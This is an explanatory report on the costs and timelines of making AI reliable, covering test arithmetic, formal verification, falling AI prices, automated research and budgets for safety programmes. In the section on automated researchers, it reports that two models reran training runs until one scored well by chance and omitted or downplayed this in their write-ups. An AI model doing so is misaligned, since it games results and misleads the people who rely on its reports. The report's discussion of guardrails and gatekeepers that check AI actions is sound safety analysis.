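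To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs to run about 3 million trials without a failure. At an invented price of 10 pence for each automatically checked trial, that costs £300,000. If a person has to check each result for £2, it costs £6 million. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so it costs ten times as much.

The system also has to be better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that only just meets it, failing on average once in a million trials, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure. One that is ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in all to support the same claim. And if the team changes the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials no longer measure the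 reliability of the system it plans to sell.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Waymo did not approach 275 million miles until 2026, years after it began carrying passengers.

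Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing alone could never show that critical flight software is reliable enough. Its designers aim for a failure probability of about one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Testing to that standard would take one computer more than a million years, or 10,000 computers 114 years. Butler and Finelli estimated that testing can establish a failure rate no lower than about one in 10 million hours. Teams can test software agents much faster, but the test requests must still resemble the ones customers will send. Testing an agent on a million variations of a few hundred old requests provides little evidence about how it will handle a new kind of request.

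Redundancy gets round the limit only if the team can show that the parts fail independently. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 and an independent checker misses one error in 1,000, the pair lets through one in a million, and the team can test each half with a few thousand trials. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could show the independence without testing the pair. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found in 1986 that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models have the same weakness. A 2025 study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

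### Proof as an alternative

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Its cost depends on the size and complexity of the system rather than on the number of nines in the reliability target. A complete proof covers every input the specification allows, including those that occur once in a billion trials.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware). An Australian team led by Gerwin Klein reported the proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, or roughly half a working day per line of kernel code. Testing had found 16 bugs, and the proof uncovered another 144.

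The team spent about nine of the 20 person-years on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. They expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof, so a forecast based on seL4's total would be too high for a second attempt. It could easily be too low for a larger system. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found that the length of proofs from seL4 and other projects grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement. Changes also require more verification. One new feature that made up less than 5% of seL4's code took a person-year to verify again.

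DARPA tested a cheaper approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified only the most critical parts and used seL4 to isolate the rest, such as the camera software. Professional hackers then had six weeks with the source code and control of the camera software, but could not reach the flight controls. One team's failure to break in is limited evidence, but the programme showed that a small verified core can protect a much larger system from one kind of failure. Supporters of proof-carrying AI hope to contain an unverified neural network in the same way.

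### How far AI has reduced the cost

AI can now write many proofs that once needed specialists. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the reasoning, but on only 27% in Lean, which automates less of it. On a related test of proofs in Dafny, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, though most of the programs in these tests were short.

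AI systems have since written longer proofs. In September 2025, Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, working from an outline by human mathematicians. A human-led project had made only partial progress on it in 18 months. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

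None of these projects gives a figure in person-years to compare with seL4's 20. As a rough estimate, if AI did nine-tenths of the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4, about one would be left, less than the 2.2 that the kernel itself took. Most of the work would then be deciding what the system should do and specifying it precisely. A faster prover does little to help with this work, and a team building an AI agent has to do it without the agreed statement of the theorem that mathematicians start with.

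### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof can be correct and still not cover the failure that matters. The airline could specify that its agent never refunds more than the customer paid and never refunds the same ticket twice, and a team could prove that the payment software enforces both rules. Neither rule stops the agent from cancelling the wrong passenger's flight, and nobody knows how to write a complete specification of what a customer meant.

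A proof also depends on assumptions about things outside the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and the processor worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a processor flaw that lets attackers infer secrets from the timing of operations. The seL4 proof remained valid, but it gave no protection against Spectre because it had not modelled timing.

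Experience with other verified software is similar. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which coordinate many computers, and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the proven parts. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan ran more than 100 million automated tests on Morrison's compression library. He found no memory errors in the library's own code, but he found one in the Lean software that runs it and a way to crash a part that nobody had verified.

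A verified system is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions. If the airline's specification and its model of customers' requests are wrong in one of every 10,000 cases, the agent can have at most four nines of reliability. To show that the error rate is no higher than that, the team would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

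## How falling prices and automated research change an estimate

In the earlier example, the 3 million trials needed to show that a system fails less than once in a million times cost £300,000. If prices keep falling as fast as they have recently, the same trials could cost about £23,000 a year later. An estimate for a bridge goes out of date more slowly, because steel and labour prices usually change by a few per cent a year and building methods change little before work begins. In AI, both prices and methods can change a lot within a project's first year. ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, has revised its plans partly for this reason.

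### How fast prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 million today would cost about $7.7 million a year from now.

The rate at which prices fall varies a lot. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A team whose task suits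 a two-year-old model should plan on the slower rate.

Other researchers have found slower declines.

| Study | What it measures | Fall in a year | $100m becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold | $7.7m |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold | $10m–$20m |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price at fixed capability, weighted by use | 71% | $29m |
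| Zhu | List price per token at fixed capability | 40% | $60m |

The second row comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), the third from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) and the last from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Zhu related the prices of hundreds of models to their capability, so the result describes the whole market, while Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest option. A team that can switch freely to the cheapest suitable model will do better than Zhu's average. That average is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% a year. Half of the fall came in two months, when new models went on sale, and Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

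AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. A newer model can charge less per token and still cost as much per task if it uses more tokens. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but this is weak evidence because the data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in mid-2026. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that could end.

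Models already on sale barely get cheaper, which is a problem for teams that need reliability. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the price of an existing version fell by an average of 14% a year, but it rose by about 11% when the average was weighted by usage. Nearly all the savings come from switching to a new model. A team that has tested one version 3 million times can't assume that a cheaper one fails as rarely, so it has to repeat the tests or keep paying the old price.

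### When waiting beats starting

Suppose a team needs a result that would cost $100 million today, all of it spent on running AI models. At Roodman and Bye's rate, waiting a year would save about $92 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the team values the losses from a year's delay at less than that, including lost sales and any harm the result would have prevented.

If each year of delay costs *D*, then starting after *t* years costs, in millions of dollars,

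100 / 13^*t* + *D* × *t*

The first term shrinks as the team waits and the second grows. The total is lowest when the remaining price equals *D* divided by 2.56, the natural logarithm of 13. If a year's delay costs $20 million, the team should start when the price has fallen to $7.8 million, which happens after almost exactly a year. Waiting a second year would cost another $20 million and save about $7 million.

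The decision also depends on whose rate is right. If a year's delay costs $60 million, waiting a year lowers the total to $68 million at Roodman and Bye's rate but raises it to $120 million at Zhu's.

Most research programmes spend much of their money on people. If a £50 million programme spends £10 million on running models, waiting a year saves at most £9.2 million, and salaries will probably rise. The team would do better to start the theoretical work now and leave the largest tests until the end. After three years, tests that cost £10 million today would cost about £5,000 at the fastest rate in the table and £2.2 million at the slowest. Either would be a small part of the £50 million budget.

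The rule fails if the target rises while the team waits. Each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many trials, so if a funder or regulator adds a nine to the target during the year, waiting would only reduce the cost of testing from $100 million to $77 million. A team that always wants the best model may save nothing by waiting, because companies tend to sell each new model at about the price of the one it replaces. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

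The rule also fails if the missing piece is an idea. A formal definition of harm, for example, can't be bought, so it has no price that can fall. Waiting helps only if someone else finds the definition or better AI makes it easier to find, and if every team waits for the others, nobody will be working on it.

### The cost of training the largest models

A team that trains a new architecture from scratch and wants it to match the best models faces rising costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise about 14-fold in three years. If a competitive model costs £50 million to train when the team writes its proposal, a competitive model three years later would cost about £690 million.

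Companies' total spending on computing has grown even faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These totals show the scale of the competition, but not the cost of training one model, because they include the cost of serving customers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

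A team that adds a verifier to somebody else's model doesn't have this expense. A research team with its own architecture can avoid most of it by testing at a small scale, but it then has to convince a funder that the design will work at full size. Many of the chemical plants RAND studied fell short even after a successful pilot plant.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead anyone can forecast the cost of a technology. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. For each one, they took a past date, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years, and extended it forward. They then compared 6,391 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

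In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a bad year leaves the cost higher than expected in every later year. The forecaster also has to estimate the steady amount from a few years of data, and any mistake in it has a larger effect each year. If the forecast reaches *τ* years ahead and uses *m* past changes, the average squared error grows in proportion to

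*τ* + *τ*² / *m*

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged rate. With five past changes, the sum is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 10 + 20 = 30 for a ten-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so on the logarithmic scale it is five times as large for the ten-year forecast.

The table applies this formula to three of the technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's figures for how much each one's costs varied from year to year. A factor of 2 means that a forecast of £1 million has a typical range of £500,000 to £2 million.

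| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical error after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 14 |

The true errors were somewhat larger, because years of fast progress tended to cluster, as did years of slow progress. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a new technology's costs will clearly fall.

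Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also less predictable. This suggests that AI costs will be hard to forecast, because the price of a benchmark score has fallen faster than the cost of any of those technologies, and the detailed data go back only to 2023. Changing the forecasting method is unlikely to help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies have made. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

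A one-year forecast of AI prices is worth making, but a forecast for the fifth year of a programme is mostly a guess. A funder could therefore reprice the remaining work every year instead of fixing the budget at the start.

### Speeding up part of the work

AI can also shorten a programme by doing some of the research. The benefit depends on how much of the work it speeds up, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

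1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*)

Suppose a programme would take six years, with three spent on programming and experiments and three on deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI makes the programming and experiments ten times faster, they take about four months and the whole programme takes 3.3 years. Even if they took no time, the programme would still last three years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Six-year programme if that share is 10 times faster | If that share takes no time |
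|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 95% | 10 months | 4 months |

The law assumes that the team does the same work in the same proportions. If experiments become very cheap, the team can try a hundred designs instead of thinking hard about which one to build, and save more time than the table shows. The team can also save less time if the AI's work takes longer to check than a colleague's would.

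### What automated researchers have achieved

The evidence so far suggests that AI is better at carrying out research than at inventing methods or judging which ideas are good.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent something as good as a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

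Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeats in its final write-up. A team using these models would have to pay someone to check every result.

Two newer models did not fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. This was a single task, though, and they note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier.

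In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, and a repeat with a second model had the same problems. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs, which protects against hindsight bias. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the graders knew the subject unusually well.

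Agents have done much better on problems with a clear measure of success. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures", Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging for making existing models more dependable, but someone had already worked out how to measure each failure, and methods that work on small models may not work on large ones.

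Choosing which research to do is harder to automate. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. This is weak evidence that the model has any judgement, because random guessing on 92 pairs would reach 60% about one time in 25, and this was the highest score among several models. Newer models did no better than chance when Sarah Wang repeated the test in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE" (November 2026). Experts often disagree with each other too, as the human figure suggests, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

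Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. In an earlier attempt that February, AI had failed every task one researcher tried to hand over.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that by the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI's researchers were also using Sol to find bugs, run experiments and improve their training systems.

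If an intern is someone who can complete a technical job with little guidance, OpenAI roughly met its target. But the same model did poorly when Epoch AI asked it to invent a method, and its write-up was misleading, which would be a serious problem in a human intern. The target was defined too loosely to determine whether OpenAI met it, as were the promises of many earlier AI programmes.

The companies' own figures suggest that AI does a lot of their research work. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens each OpenAI researcher generates more than doubled with GPT-5.6, and that people at Anthropic make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its work. Neither figure measures progress, because a researcher can generate twice as many tokens without learning twice as much, and the few decisions left to people may be the ones that matter most. Anthropic says that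 Claude handles incremental work between major changes of approach, and a new architecture is one of those changes.

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Even if this is right, it may not apply to a small team working on formal specifications, because a leading AI company has far more computing power than such a team and much of its research aims to raise scores that a computer can calculate.

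### Which parts of a reliability programme get cheaper

The largest savings are likely in work that a computer can check. This includes running tests with automatic scoring, writing ordinary software, proving that software meets a specification and reducing failures that can already be measured. A forecaster can reasonably expect this work to cost much less by the third year of a programme than in the first, if the amount of work stays the same.

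Costs are falling much less, if at all, where the work depends on human judgement. People still have to decide what counts as harm, choose between untested designs and read the AI's results closely enough to notice cheating. Evidence from real use also takes time to collect. An airline can simulate a million requests overnight, but it has to wait for a real storm to see how its agent handles one. The cost of training a model that can compete with the best is rising.

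A programme's total cost may therefore fall only slightly, even if the mix of spending changes a lot. If software can score the unattended airline agent's 300,000 test requests for 10 pence each now, the test costs £30,000 today and perhaps £2,300 in a year. If a clerk has to check each one for £2, the test costs £600,000 both today and in a year.

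## Published budgets and deadlines for safer AI designs

Several organisations have published a budget, a deadline or both for building safer kinds of AI. The budgets range from about $40 million to more than €30 billion, and most of the deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029. Only the largest budget comes from adding up the costs of the work. Most of the others are the amounts that a funder, donors or investors made available.

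### Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, had also led the paper on guaranteed safe AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a process that lets an AI system control something such as a power grid only after a proof that the AI will stay within agreed limits.

The gatekeeper uses leading AI models that already exist, adapted for three jobs:

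1. Some models help scientists and engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm. People check every change.
2. Other models search for a proof that a proposed controller meets the specification. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
3. A training process adjusts the controller, which is a neural network, to make it easier to verify.

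The operator installs the controller only if the chance of an unsafe outcome is below a set limit for every starting condition in the model. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In a later version of the plan, Dalrymple added a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails verification. The backup performs less well but is safe in more situations.

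According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The original goal was a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or running clinical trials, where full use of the AI would be worth billions of pounds. The AI had to beat existing methods on both performance and robustness. The £59 million was therefore the price of tools and a proof of concept, not an estimate of the cost of making general-purpose AI safe.

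### Why the plan allowed 15 years

Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and companies that they could limit their use of the most advanced AI to systems with safety guarantees until they had defences against dangerous AI. He thought they might agree if the limits lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in that time.

These conditions come from a simple game with two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses a safe design or a mainstream one. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and the safe design has a 0.6% chance. A player who chooses the safe design while the other chooses the mainstream one has a 5% chance of winning the race, and the loser of a race to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the value.

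Safety costs money because the players earn less until the restrictions end. If the restrictions last *T* years and the safe systems earn a fraction *α*₀ of the unrestricted profits during that time, the fraction of the total value that remains is

*α* = *α*₀(1 − *γ*^*T*) + *γ*^*T*

Here *γ* is 1/1.0533, because Dalrymple discounted future profits at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time. For a successful programme, he assumed that *T* would be 10 years and *α*₀ about 17%, which makes *α* about 66%. The table shows what each choice is worth to a player under these assumptions, on a scale where 1 is the value of winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no disaster.

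| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **You choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is safety (0.66 against 0.51) or racing (0.28 against 0.08). Mutual safety and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. A successful programme would have made a safety agreement stable, but both sides would still have had to trust each other enough to make it.

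With *α*₀ at 5%, the agreement is stable in this model only if the restrictions last about 14 years or less, which is roughly Dalrymple's condition. The limit depends heavily on the assumed 50% risk of disaster, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption about two possible outcomes, not from evidence about AI. If the players believe the risk is 30%, the limit falls to about seven years, and at 10% it falls to about two.

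The 15 years is therefore the longest delay the players would accept. A delay shorter than that is a condition for success, not a forecast of how long the research will take. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 perceived the safe route as taking 30 years and earning 3% of the unrestricted profits. He hoped the programme would change that perception to 13 years and 6%, and that the true figures would be even better.

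### How Safeguarded AI changed

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation that would adapt AI models to work as a gatekeeper. It offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for applications, it cancelled the award.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were also higher than expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the specialised team was meant to develop. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably not pick any of the applicants, one colleague asked why they should not stop at once.

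In early 2024, Dalrymple thought ARIA would have to pay for these abilities. Progress was faster than he forecast, and less than two years later he expected AI companies to supply them. This did not make the programme cheaper. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs, to make them more ambitious and deliver them sooner.

ARIA also scaled back its plans for applications. It had funded small early projects in physical industries and planned to fund larger ones. One early team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their processes. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that the early projects will finish but the larger phase will not go ahead. ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer AI through a much safer channel than a general chat service. ARIA explains that progress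 had disproved its assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available.

Most of the money for applications now goes to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software. ARIA is funding eight projects with a total of £22 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control. He expected results sooner in computing than in physical industries because developers there can test and correct ideas quickly. ARIA also has experience in this field, since its chief executive, Kathleen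 Fisher, once led DARPA's HACMS programme.

In the May 2026 plan, Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also gives up the original route to international agreement. She thinks a timely consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before and focuses on making society more resilient. As the tools improve, they could still be applied to energy, transport and medical devices. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

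If Safeguarded AI closes on time, it will probably show no overrun in cost or schedule. But ARIA will have dropped one of the programme's three original parts and replaced most of another. The Human Brain Project also finished on time after its leaders changed its goals. ARIA had better reasons to change, because paying for abilities that were about to become available would have wasted the money. Even so, a forecaster who adds Safeguarded AI to a reference class should compare the result with its 2024 goal as well as its 2026 goal.

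### Dalrymple's earlier and larger plan

Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, had a more ambitious version of the idea. Kolly and Segerie described it in 2023 in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. AI systems close to human ability would turn much of human knowledge into one mathematical model of the world. Developers would train a powerful AI inside that model, prove that it would avoid catastrophes there, and then use it in the real world.

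Dalrymple agreed that building the world model would be among humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The collider cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs, or about €3 billion, which is more than 40 times the budget of Safeguarded AI. Kolly and Segerie gave no itemised costs, but compared the task to detailed simulations that people have already built, such as Microsoft Flight Simulator. They suggested that extracting the important knowledge from two million scientific papers might be only a little harder for a capable AI.

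The plan depended on several hypotheses, each of which could fail separately. The world model had to be accurate enough for a proof about it to hold in reality, yet simple enough to train an AI on. People had to be able to list enough of the things the AI must not do. Dalrymple thought this was easier than specifying everything people value, just as a listener can protect their hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels without understanding it. Finally, computers had to be able to verify large neural networks. Kolly and Segerie reported rapid progress, from verifying networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to networks of a million in 2022. But for AI that takes a series of actions, verification worked only in simple environments.

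They also published a roadmap for the case in which everything went as fast as possible:

| Stage | Target date |
|---|---|
| Early research and small experiments | Third quarter of 2023 |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Companies formally commit to the plan | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 |
| International consortium to build the system | 2029 |

Readers objected to both the cost and the dates. One thought, from intuition rather than calculation, that the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6". A reader who worked on quantum chemistry simulations wrote that modelling a cube one nanometre across could occupy hundreds of processors for days. Another asked whether a world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in every computer. If it did, the developers might also have to verify the world's hardware and software,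 and the comparison with the collider would be far too optimistic.

Supporters replied that the model could be much coarser than a full simulation. It could reject any action that it could not show to be safe, so nobody would have to find every security flaw in advance. This approach lowers the cost of the model but reduces what the AI can do. One sceptic doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe, which they considered a minimum for useful AI.

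Some of the disagreement was about how reliable the system needed to be. One reader thought Dalrymple was aiming for more than 95% confidence of success, and that a less precise model, tested in many simulated worlds, could reach about 80%. Another reader, who was greatly impressed by Dalrymple, gave the plan a 10% to 20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to large language models within a couple of years. This is one of the few published probabilities of success for any of these programmes.

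Kolly and Segerie had their own criticisms of the plan. Its many parts all had to work, and the leading companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The plan also relied on a new method of reasoning about uncertainty that, by one account, only three people fully understood.

About two years later, one of the two authors reviewed the roadmap. Political progress had been better than expected, since Dalrymple had obtained ARIA's money, but the technical work was behind schedule. The early experiments were meant to include a toy version of the method based on the video game Super Mario, but nobody had published one. The author called the lack of prototypes his main concern. A researcher who had studied the method for six months replied that he couldn't tell what such a toy version would be. Missing such a small, early target is a useful warning, though the team may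 also have defined the target badly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

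Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 members to other teams. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

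According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or very little until the last year. If the computers OpenAI had in July 2023 cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year to run, the team would get $800 million worth of computing over four years under the first reading and $200 million under the second.

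The pledge would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power. It covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the pledged amount would be about 2% of the total two years later.

We can't tell whether four years would have been enough, because the work stopped after ten months. The case shows a risk that cost uplifts for construction do not cover, which is that a company can reassign a research team and its computers in a day. A forecaster's estimate of the chance that a programme never finishes should therefore include the chance that it loses its funding.

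### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor described earlier. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropists. Other reports at the time gave about US$30 million, so the $40 million is probably in Canadian dollars. This is the amount donors had given, not an estimate of what Scientist AI would cost to build.

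LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products, guardrails for other companies' AI, in 2027. When a model such as Claude or Gemini is about to take an action, LawZero's Scientist AI will estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. Starting with a guardrail is cheaper than competing with the best models, because a guardrail has to judge other systems' actions but not perform their tasks. In July 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that LawZero had set out a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

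Be Giant, a Canadian magazine that strongly favours LawZero's project, expects proof in 2027 that people can control AI. A working guardrail would not be enough to prove this. LawZero would also have to measure how many harmful actions the guardrail misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, since a guardrail could prevent all harm by blocking everything.

### A CERN for AI

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues and published by the European think tank ICFG, contains the most detailed budget. It proposes a European institute to invent trustworthy AI. The institute, named after the physics laboratory CERN, would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The table shows the calculation behind the central figure, where a superchip is an Nvidia product that contains two AI chips.

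| Item | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between them | €5 billion | An extra 28% within racks and 15% between racks |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with 80% use and 25% overhead |
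| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** | |

Juijn and colleagues list their assumptions, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The stated percentages give about €5.6 billion for connections, which is more than the table shows, and the stated energy price gives about €0.9 billion for energy, which is less. The two differences cancel out, so the total is right.

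The number of superchips, 200,000, matters much more. Juijn and colleagues chose it to make the institute competitive with the leading companies by 2026. OpenAI and xAI were due to have sites with 100,000 each by 2025, and OpenAI planned much larger ones for later years. The companies have since spent far more. Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the institute's three-year budget would last less than a year. The estimate may have been reasonable for the equipment listed, but that equipment would no longer be enough to compete.

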